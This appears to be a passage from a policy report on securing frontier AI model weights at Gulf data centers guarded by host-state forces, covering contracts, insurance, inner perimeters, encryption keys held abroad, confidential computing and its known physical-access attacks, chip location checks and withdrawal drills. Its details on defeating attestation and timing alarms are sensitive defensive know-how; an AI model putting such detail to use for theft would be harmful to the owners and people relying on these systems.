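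A police force is unlikely to accept any of this. The owner may do better to put the financial risk on a state-linked landlord or joint-venture partner, which has commercial assets and routinely signs arbitration clauses. The lease could suspend the rent and require the landlord to make a daily payment whenever host-state forces keep the owner's staff out for more than 48 hours. Covington cautions that local law may not fully recognize these fixed damages, so the amount should be close to the real loss. Covington also notes that sovereign investors may want consent rights over key operational decisions. The owner should exclude emergency shutdown and staff evacuation from those rights.

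The guard agreement should name a senior official and a company executive who must speak to each other within an hour when an urgent dispute arises. Arbitration is too slow for a dispute at the gate, since even an emergency arbitrator under the International Chamber of Commerce's rules normally has 15 days to decide.

### Political-risk insurance

Private insurers and public agencies, including MIGA, sell political-risk insurance. Besides expropriation and war damage, some policies cover a state's refusal to pay an arbitration award.

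The terms of the insurance policy matter more than the maximum payout. Expropriation cover often has a waiting period of six months or more, so it would not pay for a three-week closure of the gate unless the policy also covered short interruptions. The owner should show the insurer the guard agreement before signing it or the policy, and report any later changes. If the owner lets police into the inner perimeter without telling the insurer, the insurer may argue that it never agreed to cover that risk.

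### Why compensation does not recover copied weights

Compensation can't restore the secrecy of copied weights the way it can replace a server. The owner would first have to prove the theft, and the host's police would control much of the evidence. An insurer that covers physical loss could argue that nothing is missing. An expropriation claim would face a similar problem, because the owner would still have the model and could still sell access to it.

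The size of the loss would also be hard to settle. If the model cost $500 million to train, the owner could argue that the thief had saved that amount and gained a year on its competitors. The host could answer that the owner's revenue had barely changed and that rivals would soon have caught up. Even if the tribunal awarded the full $500 million, the thief could keep using the model, improve it or pass it on.

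## Technical measures that limit what guards can reach

No payment can make a copied model secret again, so the owner should design the site on the assumption that whoever controls the perimeter may one day be hostile. A hostile force could still shut the site down, but a good design prevents it from obtaining readable weights or customer records.

### An inner perimeter that the owner runs

At an ordinary building, doors and walls buy time for the police to arrive. Where the police may be the intruders, the barriers only have to hold until the machines inside have erased their secrets. The owner can estimate how long that is:

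barrier time > time to detect + time to decide + time to erase

Suppose sensors detect a forced door within one minute, someone abroad takes five minutes to decide whether to erase the machines' encryption keys, and erasing them takes one more minute. The barriers then have to last a little over seven minutes. This is achievable, because European standards rate the strongest commercial security doors at 20 minutes against power tools, but the walls, floor and ceiling must be as strong as the door.

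The inner perimeter should enclose the server halls, the camera and badge control room, the room where outside fiber lines enter the building, and the consoles for the management network. Administrators use this network to restart servers or change their basic software, even on machines that are switched off. FAI warns that a breach of this network can spread across a whole cluster, and recommends giving it the strictest protection. No network socket in the gatehouse or the power yard should connect to it.

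Locks, cameras and badge readers need their own batteries, because the guards may control the power yard. Doors can open freely from the inside for fire safety and stay locked from the outside. If the fire service insists on a master key, the owner can keep it in a sealed box with an alarm.

A tenant can get most of this protection if the lease gives it a whole hall with solid walls. A wire cage in a shared hall is much weaker, because people outside the cage can see the racks and may be able to reach the cables above or below them.

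Official guidance written specifically for AI data centers is only starting to appear. In July 2026 the US standards agency NIST published a first draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*. According to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, the draft concentrates on the computing environment, meaning access, management, computation and storage, so an owner will probably have to work out the rules for guards without it.

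### Sensors, seals and two-person entry

AWS already sends door alarms to its own security centers, which may be in another country. An owner that distrusts the host should also treat loss of contact with a sensor as an alarm. For example, each sensor could send a signed signal every 30 seconds, and the center abroad could raise the alarm after three missed signals. An intruder who cut the cable would then have about 90 seconds before the center noticed.

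Ordinary cable faults would cause many false alarms, so the signals should travel by two routes, such as fiber and satellite. The host can jam a satellite link, and its telecoms regulator will usually have to license the terminal. The owner should apply for that license, and for permission to send camera footage abroad, while relations with the host are good.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the US AI safety nonprofit MIRI, proposes much more thorough monitoring for data centers that an outside party doesn't trust. It combines physical monitoring, isolation from outside networks, and memory wiping. The system is meant to verify how a site uses its chips, but an owner could use the same methods to watch a building from abroad.

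Tamper-evident seals show that someone has opened a machine, but only if a trusted person checks them. A 100-megawatt site with about 55,000 chips has roughly 7,000 eight-chip servers. If someone has tampered with 10 of them and the owner's staff inspect 100 at random each week, the weekly chance of finding at least one is 13 percent (1 − (1 − 10/7,000)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). Over ten weeks, the chance rises to about 76 percent. Electronic switches that report every opened case are therefore much better than seals alone, and staff can focus visual inspections on the few machines that store weights or keys.

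Some key-storage devices erase their contents when someone breaks into the case. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes similar protection for AI chips, with a secure enclosure around the chip and a separate processor that enforces rules on its use. This would require modified hardware that owners can't order today.

Two-person entry means nobody can be alone with the servers. But the host government can put pressure on both employees, their families or their visas, so their chances of secretly working for it aren't independent. If each employee had a 2 percent chance, pairs of informants would be more common than the one in 2,500 expected if the chances were independent (0.02² = 0.0004). The owner should pair people with different nationalities and managers where it can, and require a third person abroad to approve each entry to the most sensitive rooms.

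Staff at the loading dock also have to check inside the equipment. IAPS warns that an attacker can tamper with servers, cables, and cooling and power systems before installation, so seals the owner adds on arrival may be too late. The manufacturer should seal the equipment at the factory. On arrival, staff should keep it in a separate room and compare its built-in software with the manufacturer's signed version before connecting anything. These checks may still miss a cleverly altered chip. A good stock of checked spares helps, because a technician with a failed cooling pump and no spare will be tempted to install a new one unchecked.

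The contract with the manufacturer also needs to cover failed drives. Manufacturers often want these back under warranty, so the owner should pay extra to keep and destroy them.

### Following one set of weights

Encryption protects model weights in storage, but a chip has to decrypt them to use them. Confidential computing addresses much of this weakness with chip features that keep data encrypted in memory and isolated from other software during processing. It works with remote attestation, a cryptographic report that lets a distant party check which hardware and software a machine is running.

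Suppose an American company sends a 2-terabyte model to a site in Abu Dhabi:

1. **Encrypted storage.** The company encrypts the weights at home with a 256-bit key and sends only the encrypted file. Soldiers who seized the storage servers now would hold 2 terabytes of meaningless data. A computer that tried a billion billion keys a second would need more than 10⁵¹ years to try them all.
2. **Keys outside the host state.** The key stays in a tamper-resistant device in the United States, and nobody in Abu Dhabi can retrieve it. An occupier still has only the encrypted file, and would gain nothing by threatening the shift manager. The owner should make sure the host knows this, since it protects the staff only if the people making threats believe it.
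3. **Remote attestation.** A server asks for the key and sends a report signed with a secret built into its chips. The key service in the United States compares the report with a list of approved machines and software, and also checks that the site's sensors show no alarm. If an occupier has changed the server's software, the report doesn't match and the service refuses. The occupier holds the servers and the file but can't run the model.
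4. **Use in protected memory.** Once the report passes, the service sends the key in a form that only the protected part of that server can read. The server decrypts the weights and starts answering users. A spy with the server's administrator password would see only encrypted memory. But an occupier now holds a running machine with a usable copy of the weights inside it, and the chips' protection is all that keeps the weights secret. The occupier may also be able to put questions to the model.
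5. **Key withdrawal.** The company stops issuing keys and orders the server to erase its key and the decrypted weights. If the order arrives, the occupier is back to holding an encrypted file and some expensive chips.

The main weakness of the last step is that an occupier can cut the cable before the order arrives, so permission to use the key should expire automatically. If the approved software erases everything unless the key service renews its permission every 15 minutes, an occupier who cuts the cable gets at most 15 more minutes of use. But any ordinary network fault longer than 15 minutes also stops the service, and reloading thousands of servers could take hours. Withdrawal also does nothing about copies already made, and the owner must decide in advance who may order a withdrawal.

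The parts of this sequence exist. *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing*, from the software company Red Hat, describes the same order, in which the system unlocks the model only after attestation. A white paper on such systems by the security firm Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, and the AI company Anthropic treats protecting users' data and protecting the model as two aspects of the same design. There appears to be no public record of an owner running a frontier model this way in the Gulf.

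IFP recommends confidential computing to address foreign governments' concerns about sovereignty, because it can also stop the American operator from reading local data. An owner could therefore present it to Emirati officials as protection for their country's health records as well as the owner's model weights.

The owner has to check each type of chip separately. elsiejang1 notes in the online essay *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that AI companies use chips from several makers with different security designs, and that weights are only as secure as the weakest chip or data center that runs them. The key service should not release keys to machines that lack the necessary protection, even when the site is short of capacity.

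### What physical access does to confidential computing

RAND's 2024 report strongly recommends confidential computing, when available, for its two highest security levels, according to Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. But research published in 2025 showed that people with physical access to a running server can defeat some of the protections confidential computing provides.

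In October 2025, *TEE.fail*, by researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, extended the early findings from older servers to recent Intel and AMD server processors. Nvidia's confidential computing for AI chips relies on those processors, so the finding also undermines the attestation of Nvidia's chips, as SecurityWeek reported. A compromised machine could therefore pass the third step above and receive the key from the key service.

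Intel and AMD did not treat this as a fault to repair. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel maintained that its products aren't meant to withstand such physical attacks. AMD gave the same reason in its October 2025 security notice and said it planned no fix.

Their position is reasonable for a cloud company in its own well-guarded building. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that such data centers resist these attacks better because the attacker has to reach the machine. The technical primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains that AMD's protection relies on whoever physically hosts a running machine not to attack the hardware. An owner can't count on that when host-state forces control the building. The primer adds that attestation proves which code a machine loaded but not that the code is free of errors.

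The hardware has changed little since. According to *TEE Anchor* (September 2026), fixing the underlying weakness requires new memory-encryption hardware inside the processor. Servers already in use will remain exposed, so an owner ordering new ones should ask the manufacturer whether they include this hardware. Companies still sell the technology, and Gillin (2026), in *Vast Data launches confidential computing service for sensitive workloads*, reported one such launch in September.

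Ordinary attestation shows what code a machine is running but not where the machine is. In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek (2025) added cryptographic evidence that the machine is in a particular data center, and got the system working on Google Cloud. This would help the key service reject a server that a thief had taken elsewhere, but it would help much less if soldiers occupied the approved building, because the machine would still be in the approved location.

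These attacks need skill, special equipment and time next to a running machine. A guard at the gate has none of these, and confidential computing should also protect against a dishonest administrator and most remote hackers. The most dangerous person is probably a technician who secretly works for the host and can return to the same server repeatedly. Soldiers who break in threaten the weights less if the permissions expire before they can set up their equipment. The owner therefore needs both confidential computing and a well-run inner perimeter.

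### RAND's secure inference data center

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a design meant to protect trained models from the most capable states. The design aims to meet SL5, RAND's highest security level, and has three main elements.

RAND proposes dividing the system into strictly separate partitions, so that a break-in to one doesn't give access to the others. For example, the machines that receive users' requests can be separate from those that hold the weights.

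One-way links called data diodes connect the partitions. A diode typically has a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so data cannot travel back, whatever software an attacker installs. An inference site needs links in both directions, and a thief could try to hide pieces of the weights in the outgoing answers, so the outgoing link must also be slow. At 1 megabit per second, copying a 2-terabyte model would take about 185 days.

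The third element is formal verification of the most important components, including the rules for passing data between partitions. Engineers prove mathematically that a component does what its specification describes. This is practical only for simple parts, so RAND limits each part to the few features it needs. A proof doesn't rule out mistakes in the specification or physical damage to the hardware.

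RAND accepts severe restrictions in return: limited connectivity, fixed software and entry for only a few people. The design would be a poor fit for a public chatbot that changes every few weeks or a cloud region where thousands of companies run their own programs. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It says companies could build such sites now with proven technology, but it recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so the sites are unlikely to be on sale soon.

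The design is still progress. In a talk titled *Security*, Thiergart (2025), one of the leaders of the SL5 effort, listed as an open question whether a site could run inference at SL5 at all. RAND says it can, for customers who accept the restrictions.

The owner of a commercial site in the Gulf would have trouble finding those customers. Military and intelligence agencies are the most likely to accept fixed software and little connectivity, but their work could make the building a lawful target. The owner could more easily adopt one part of the design, such as a data diode that lets sensor readings out but no commands in.

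### Chip location checks

Governments and chipmakers developed location checks to stop smuggling. The most promising kind works because no signal can travel faster than light. A server in a known place sends a challenge to the chip, which signs it with a built-in key and replies. Data moves through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 2 milliseconds of the server sending the challenge, the chip is at most 200 kilometers from the server.

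Location verification can show that a chip in Abu Dhabi isn't in China, but it can't distinguish Abu Dhabi from Dubai, and it doesn't show who controls the building. If soldiers occupied the site and left the chips running, every location check would still be accurate. An occupier could also disconnect the chips, and an owner abroad would have trouble telling that from a power cut.

In *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) judges this method the best available when physical inspections back it up. CSET found that the method would be affordable, though not cheap, and would give investigators useful leads. It also warns that the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

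Nvidia already offers its customers a version of this through a free tool called Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025 and made generally available in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). The tool also monitors the health of chips and checks their integrity, which could help an owner notice tampering. On 1 December 2026, IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported that Nvidia would require non-US "neoclouds", companies that mainly rent out AI chips, to use the tool so that the Commerce Department can audit them. The requirement might cover a Gulf company such as Core42, but the announcement doesn't name any firms.

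Two days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that the tool was in use but that some customers or countries might not accept it, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). A host government could therefore decide whether the checks run.

Congress may make such checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, cleared the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department one year after the law takes effect to require that exported advanced chips have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show illegal diversion. Periodic on-site audits would qualify. Rehman objects that the audits need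 not be random, so a cheat could prepare for them.

The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. Its supporters want to attach it to the annual defense bill, and on 3 December Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott signaled support for a group of chip measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

Supporters argue that location checks would deter theft and let honest buyers prove they still have their chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds that this could make export rules easier to follow. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, expects the United States to approve more exports if it can check where chips go, and says the method protects privacy.

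The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposes compulsory location features, warns that they could create vulnerabilities in the systems that depend on the chips. The chip industry's main US trade group called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The doubt about feasibility looks weak. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said that Nvidia staff had told him privately that the mandates were feasible. Nvidia has since deployed a similar tool.

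The strength of the security objection depends on the design. Software that collects detailed data about a whole site and sends it to the manufacturer is a more attractive target than a chip that only answers a signed challenge, which gives an attacker little to exploit. Either design offers little benefit to an owner worried about its guards, because an occupier would most likely run the chips without moving them.

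### Remote disabling

Chips that could be switched off from abroad would deter seizure more strongly, because the host would gain only the building and unusable hardware. Nvidia offers no such feature. Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking*, reports that the company confirmed its location software has no "kill switch". The part of the Chip Security Act that Rehman quotes covers detecting diversion and doesn't mention disabling chips.

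Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in an August 2025 blog post that built-in kill switches would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. The hacking argument is much stronger for kill switches than for location checks, because anyone who stole the ability to send the shutdown command could stop every chip that accepted it, including those in hospitals and banks.

The argument about trust is also strong in the Gulf, where Abu Dhabi is moving public services onto American cloud systems. A kill switch would let Washington stop those services during a dispute, so the host would worry about the chips as the owner worries about the guards. Some governments object even to tracking, and Vietnam Star reports that Chinese officials warned Nvidia against building it into its chips.

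A simple shutdown command might not work in a seizure, because the occupier could disconnect the network first. Requiring each chip to receive a fresh license at regular intervals would be more reliable. With a 30-day license, an occupier would get at most 30 days of use, or about 2 percent of a chip's four-year working life. But a war that cut the site's communications for a month would also disable the chips for their owner.

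An owner can get much of the protection it needs from key withdrawal, which disables the model but not the hardware. The host could still load another model onto the chips, so withdrawal does less to deter seizure than a kill switch. But it does less harm if someone triggers it by mistake, and it doesn't require a new kind of chip.

### How the measures compare

The ratings below are judgments about a site where host-state forces control the perimeter. "Deployed" means companies already use the measure somewhere, "demonstrated" means researchers have built a working version, and "proposed" means it exists only as a design or plan.

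| Measure | Espionage | Coercion | Seizure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner-run inner perimeter | High | Low | Medium; buys minutes to erase keys | Deployed |
| Sensors reporting abroad | Medium | Low; provides evidence for a complaint | Medium; gives early warning | Deployed |
| Seals and case switches | Medium | None | Low | Deployed |
| Two-person entry | Medium | None | Low | Deployed |
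| Hardware checks in and out | Medium | None | Low | Deployed |
| Encrypted storage with keys abroad | High for stored weights | Medium; staff can't hand over the key | High for weights, none for chips | Deployed |
| Confidential computing with attestation | High against guards, low against a skilled technician | None | Medium | Deployed |
| Attestation tied to a data center | Low | None | Low | Demonstrated |
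| RAND's secure inference design | High | Low | High for weights, none for chips | Proposed |
| Chip location checks | None | None | Low; detects removal but not occupation | Deployed; US mandate proposed |
| Remote disabling of chips | None | Low; may provoke the host | High if it works without a network | Proposed |

The technical measures rate low against coercion because a host can turn back fuel trucks and technicians without touching a server. To protect the weights, the owner should start by moving the encryption keys abroad. This works with existing equipment and doesn't require the host to change how it guards the perimeter.

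## Deciding what to run at the site and when to withdraw it

Moving the encryption keys abroad protects stored weights, but a running server still holds a usable copy, and the host can shut the owner out of the site. So the owner has to decide which work is worth exposing there and what would make it withdraw that work. No company appears to have published its rules for either decision at a data center guarded by host-state forces, so the ratings and thresholds below are judgments.

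### What each kind of work exposes

Brookings argues that the useful question about foreign sites is which assets and workloads can go to which countries, and on what conditions. These rows cover most of what an AI company might run in the Gulf.

| Workload | Harm from copying | Harm from interruption | Harm from losing the equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | Very high | High; delays the next model | Very high; few clusters are as large |
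| Serving a closed frontier model | Very high | Medium if other sites can take the users | Medium |
| Serving an older or open-weight model | Medium if closed, almost none if open | Low | Low to medium |
| Local customers' own work | High for the people in the records | High; the work may have nowhere else to go | Medium |

Frontier training puts the most at risk, and there is the least reason to locate it in the Gulf. A training cluster holds unfinished models and traces of the methods that produced them. Training serves no waiting users, so it can run almost anywhere with enough power.

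*The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), finds that the delay between user and server matters little for most AI uses today, although it may matter more for robots and live translation. Serving Abu Dhabi from a data center 5,000 kilometers away in Europe adds at least 50 milliseconds to each exchange, which someone reading a chatbot's answer would hardly notice. This weakens the usual reason to serve a closed model from a nearby site, which is speed.

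The developer of an open-weight model has published its weights for anyone to download, so a thief gains nothing by copying them. But if the owner has trained the model further on private data, that version needs the same protection as the data.

Serving local customers is the best reason to run a site in the host country, because the law may prohibit moving their records abroad. That restriction may also prevent the owner from moving these customers' work abroad in a crisis.

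The equipment column matters only to the company that owns the chips. If the site were seized, a developer that rents machines from Humain would lose its service but no hardware of its own.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose a company would save $60 million a year by running a 100-megawatt site in the Gulf instead of at home. If the host seized the site, the company would lose $3 billion, of which $2 billion is equipment and $1 billion is lost business. The saving disappears when the expected annual loss equals it:

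annual chance of seizure × $3 billion = $60 million

The break-even chance is therefore 2 percent a year, or about 18 percent over ten years. Nobody can measure the real chance of a seizure, so the company has to judge whether it is below that threshold.

Insurance and the ability to move customers' work both change the figure. In this example, insurance would pay $1.5 billion toward the equipment. A standing arrangement to move customers' work to sites in other countries costs $10 million a year and would save the $1 billion of business.

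| Arrangement | Annual saving left | Loss in a seizure | Break-even chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | $60 million | $3 billion | 2% |
| Insurance at 1% of the cover | $45 million | $1.5 billion | 3% |
| Insurance at 5% of the cover | None; costs exceed the saving by $15 million | $1.5 billion | None |
| Customers can move | $50 million | $2 billion | 2.5% |
| Insurance at 1%, and customers can move | $35 million | $0.5 billion | 7% |

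A protective measure raises the break-even chance only if its annual cost is less than 2 percent of the loss it prevents. Insurance at 5 percent costs too much to meet that condition, and 5 percent is a realistic price. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war cover in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold after the fighting began, to $5 million for every $100 million of cover. Expropriation cover is a different product, so the owner needs a separate quote for it.

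The owner may also struggle to buy enough insurance. *Data center values outstrip insurance capacity as AI build-out accelerates* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that up to half the value of the largest data center campuses may be uninsured. In Global Trade Review's *Risk, reframed* (2026), Zurich warns that lenders' demands for full-value cover are straining the market, while fellow insurers Coface and Allianz say they have no current concerns about capacity.

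The calculation should also include milder pressure, because it is more likely than seizure. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new 100-megawatt site earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. If the company expects a one-in-ten chance each year of a month-long closure, the expected cost is about $20 million a year, and the break-even chance of seizure falls from 2 percent to 1.3 percent. An ordinary property policy probably wouldn't cover this loss. Wood (2026) reports in *The data center risk that rarely triggers a damage-based policy* that outages without physical damage rarely trigger damage-based cover.

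### Whether the Gulf saves money at all

The $60 million saving is hypothetical, and published estimates suggest many owners wouldn't get it. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* compared a 100-megawatt site in the UAE with one in the United States and found similar total costs. GovAI, a research institute, calls its figures provisional, partly because it left out differences in how long large sites wait for a grid connection.

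Phillips-Robins and colleagues included those waits in their model. It estimated that, before the war, a UAE site was worth 3.5 percent more over its life than a US site worth about $10 billion. The difference is $350 million in present value, or about $42 million a year over twelve years at the model's 6 percent discount rate. If a seizure would cost $3 billion, a 1.4 percent annual chance of seizure would cancel out that advantage.

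The war probably removed that advantage. Two of the researchers behind the model also wrote the July analysis in Just Security, which gives a fairly mild scenario:

- Construction takes six months longer.
- Construction costs other than computers rise by 10 percent.
- War insurance costs 0.5 percent of the site's capital cost each year.

Those changes leave the UAE site worth about 1.7 percent less than the American one. Insurance alone would cost $20 million a year on a $4 billion site. In a longer war, with a year's delay and insurance at 1 percent, the gap grows to 7.8 percent. The model's makers call the wartime figures highly uncertain, but an owner who wants a Gulf site only to save money should assume there will be no saving to offset the risk of seizure.

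Extra customers could still justify the site. In the same model, 5 percent more revenue raises a site's value by about 8.5 percent, which would outweigh even the long-war penalty. The owner should therefore estimate how much business it would lose by serving the region from elsewhere. If it would lose very little, the case for building there is weak.

### A separate limit for model weights

The break-even method treats every loss as money the owner could eventually earn back. It doesn't work for copied weights, because their loss is permanent and much of the harm may fall on people other than the owner.

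Small errors in the estimated chance of theft also matter a great deal. According to *AI Security Priorities*, even the most advanced confidential-computing systems rely on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one can expose the weights. If a system has 36 components and each has a 99.9 percent chance of staying secure for a year, the chance that at least one fails is about 3.5 percent (1 − 0.999³⁶ ≈ 0.035).

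The owner should therefore decide which model weights it will allow at the site before it considers the savings. A workable rule is to send a closed model only if the owner could accept the host getting a copy. That would usually exclude the newest model and allow older ones. At the recent pace of algorithmic progress, a rival could reproduce a 16-month-old model with about a quarter of the original computing power, so stealing it saves less work. Age alone doesn't make it safe to send a model that could help with serious cyberattacks or weapons, because those abilities are still dangerous after a better model comes out.

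The limit should also cover how many places hold a copy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which is about monitoring AI treaties, suggests keeping a model's weights in a few physical locations. The UAE reportedly plans to disperse its Abu Dhabi campus, and if the owner put the same closed model at every new site, a thief would have many more places to steal it from. The owner should keep closed models at one or two sites and use the others for open-weight models and local customers. Dispersal also does little to prevent seizure, because one government could seize every site on the same day.

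### The dispute over what to host abroad

Several researchers would apply a similar limit to whole countries. Egan recommends keeping frontier training in the United States and its closest allies, while supplying other partners with enough computing power for less advanced work. Her model for an allied site is Pine Gap, a secret facility in central Australia that the United States and Australia set up by treaty in 1966 and staff jointly. In May 2025 Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy proposed letting American companies build some data centers with Gulf firms such as G42, but not letting them move their largest and most sophisticated operations to the Gulf.

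The first argument for hosting more compute abroad is energy. Egan reports that data centers in Virginia wait four to seven years for a grid connection. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy called such worries overblown in 2025, because regulators could speed up permits and reliable allies such as Canada and Norway have plenty of power. By June 2026, they and Tawil had concluded that physical limits prevented the United States from building everything at home. They still preferred hosting in a broad group of democracies to relying heavily on the Gulf. The Gulf states together generated just over 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, less than a fifth of the American total.

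In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt US site more than $500 million over its life. But the UAE's speed advantage before the war was only about two months (22 months against 24), so a six-month wartime delay would more than erase it.

Supporters also argue that American data centers abroad give the United States influence. Egan expects the country that supplies the most computing power to shape the rules for its use and to crowd out Chinese suppliers. Harithas (2025) considers confining AI infrastructure to American soil neither practical nor expedient, but concedes that each new foreign site adds another way to divert technology.

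The Iran war has divided opinion about building AI compute in the Gulf. The Middle East Institute's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* argues that the fundamental reasons to build there, including the region's investment capital, have not changed. Aalok Mehta of CSIS told reporters that the conflict had "shattered the illusion of long-term stability in the Gulf", according to The Next Web.

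The energy argument supports building abroad, but not particularly in the Gulf. Influence is a better reason to choose the region, although the US government gets most of that benefit while the owner carries the risk. An American company can also gain much of this influence by serving local hospitals, banks and ministries, without bringing its newest model weights to the region. Frontier training should therefore stay at home or with close allies. A Gulf customer who insists on the newest closed model is a harder case, but the owner can usually serve that customer from another country.

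### Warning signs and who may act on them

An owner may have days or months of warning. Mali first detained Barrick employees about seven months before a court order took away the company's mine, but Wingtech lost control of Nexperia within about a week. The owner should decide in advance which signs matter and who has the authority to respond, because a committee that first meets during a crisis will probably wait for more evidence.

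| Warning sign | Possible innocent reason | Who may act, and how |
|---|---|---|
| An unfamiliar unit replaces the guards without notice | A regional alert or a visiting official | The site manager calls the commander; the duty officer abroad pauses deliveries of new weights |
| Officers refuse an escort | A new officer doesn't know the rule | The site manager objects; the duty officer withdraws keys if the officers approach the server halls |
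| The gate repeatedly turns back technicians or fuel | New paperwork | The country manager asks the ministry; the operations chief starts moving customers |
| Officials ask who controls the keys or where staff live | Safety planning | The site manager refers the question abroad; the security chief considers whom to send home |
| Police detain a local manager | A genuine investigation | The company's lawyers arrange help; the duty officer suspends the manager's access |
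| Customs holds equipment that the host had cleared for export | A clerical mistake | The company's lawyers complain; the chief executive stops new chip shipments |
| Sensors fail while guards move toward the halls | A power fault and a real rescue | The duty officer withdraws keys at once |

One of these signs alone, except the last, seldom justifies more than a phone call. Two in the same week should count as a serious alarm, even if each has a plausible explanation.

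Steps that are easier to reverse can be left to more junior staff. Any shift manager should be able to send people home without asking. The duty officer abroad should be able to withdraw keys without approval and explain afterward. Only the chief executive or the board should decide to leave the country for good, since the company may not get permission to return.

At many sites these powers belong to different companies. The model's owner controls the keys, the operator controls the machines, and a landlord may control the gate. Their contracts should require each company to report warning signs to the others within minutes, and should rule out penalties for good-faith precautionary shutdowns.

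### The order of a withdrawal

After a serious alarm, the company should take these steps in order. Teams abroad can prepare the later steps while site staff carry out the first.

1. **People.** The site manager accounts for everyone and sends home all who aren't needed for safety. Foreign staff leave the country while commercial flights are still running. Local employees usually can't leave so easily, so they need lawyers, paid leave and written proof that they have no access to keys. Nobody should resist armed officers or stay behind to save equipment.
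2. **Keys.** The duty officer withdraws the keys. If host forces are holding staff inside, a sudden shutdown could put those people in danger. Permissions that expire automatically are safer here, because the machines stop without anyone on site doing anything that the host could punish.
3. **Workloads.** Engineers move customers to other sites, starting with hospitals and emergency services. Records that must stay in the country need a second local site, or advance permission from the host to leave in an emergency. The copies must already be elsewhere, as AWS customers in Bahrain learned in 2026.
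4. **Equipment.** Staff erase or destroy the few drives that hold keys, weights or private records, if they can do so safely and lawfully. They leave almost everything else.

Operators can't remove the servers from a large site during a crisis. A 100-megawatt site has about 7,000 eight-chip servers, which together weigh about 900 tonnes. Moving them would take 45 trucks carrying 20 tonnes each, and every truck would have to pass through the gate.

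A planned departure is much cheaper than an unplanned one. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that data centers replace their chips every four years. Just before each replacement, the old chips have lost most of their value and the new ones haven't arrived, so the owner can leave or shrink the site without abandoning much. The owner should repeat the workload comparison and the break-even calculation before each replacement order.

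### Why local staff shouldn't be able to unlock the weights

Keeping the keys abroad protects local staff from threats only if nobody at the site can approve the keys' release. Unlocking the weights should therefore require two people outside the host country, in different offices. Neither should have close family in the host country, since police can threaten relatives there. One person, on site or abroad, should be enough to lock the weights, because a mistaken lock interrupts service for only a few hours.

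Some companies give staff a duress code, an ordinary-sounding phrase that signals to a colleague that the caller is under threat. At a data center, using the code should trigger what looks like a system fault that stops new keys from being issued, and should start the evacuation plan. The code shouldn't be the main defense, because a frightened person may forget it and a guard may have overheard it in training.

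If the police detain an employee, that person should lose system access immediately but keep full pay. Staff should know this beforehand, so that they don't take the loss of access as an accusation or hide a police interview to avoid it.

### What a false alarm costs

At nearly $200 million a month, a 100-megawatt site earns about $280,000 an hour. An eight-hour shutdown costs about $2.2 million, and a week costs about $47 million. Suppose that copied weights would cost the owner $500 million and that a shutdown would prevent the theft. Eight hours offline is then worth it if the chance of a real theft is above about 0.4 percent, while a week is worth it only if the chance is more than 9 percent. The duty officer should therefore shut the site down quickly on weak evidence, but senior managers should require much stronger evidence to keep it offline.

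A shutdown loses revenue and may cut off a hospital that depends on the service. The host may also treat it as sabotage, as Niger did with Orano. The guard agreement can make that reaction less likely by describing key withdrawal as a routine safety procedure that the owner may use or test at any time.

Pausing deliveries of new weights has almost no downside, so it makes a good first response. Before restarting after a full shutdown, the owner should inspect any machine that outsiders could have reached and get approval from the two people who can unlock the weights.

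### Rehearsing the plan

Regular drills also make a real withdrawal less provocative. If the site withdraws keys from some servers every month, the guards will see nothing unusual when it does so during a dispute. The drills can be small, since taking 5 percent of a 100-megawatt site offline for four hours costs about $56,000 in lost revenue.

A useful program would include several different tests:

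- Call the duty officer at 3 a.m. with an invented alarm and time the decision. Repeat the test with that officer unreachable.
- Cut the network link to a few servers and confirm that their permissions expire on schedule.
- Run a large customer from another country for a full day.
- Check that foreign staff have valid passports, exit papers and a way to the airport that avoids the site's main gate.
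- Ask a shift manager, in a role-play, to unlock the weights for a police officer, and confirm that the manager can't.

The host's police and fire service should attend the emergency-entry rehearsals but not see the key-withdrawal tests in detail, because the response times would show them how quickly they would have to act to prevent a withdrawal. Some developers in the Middle East have already changed their in-person work rules because of the war, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, so each drill should use the staff on site that month, including a night shift with only two or three people.
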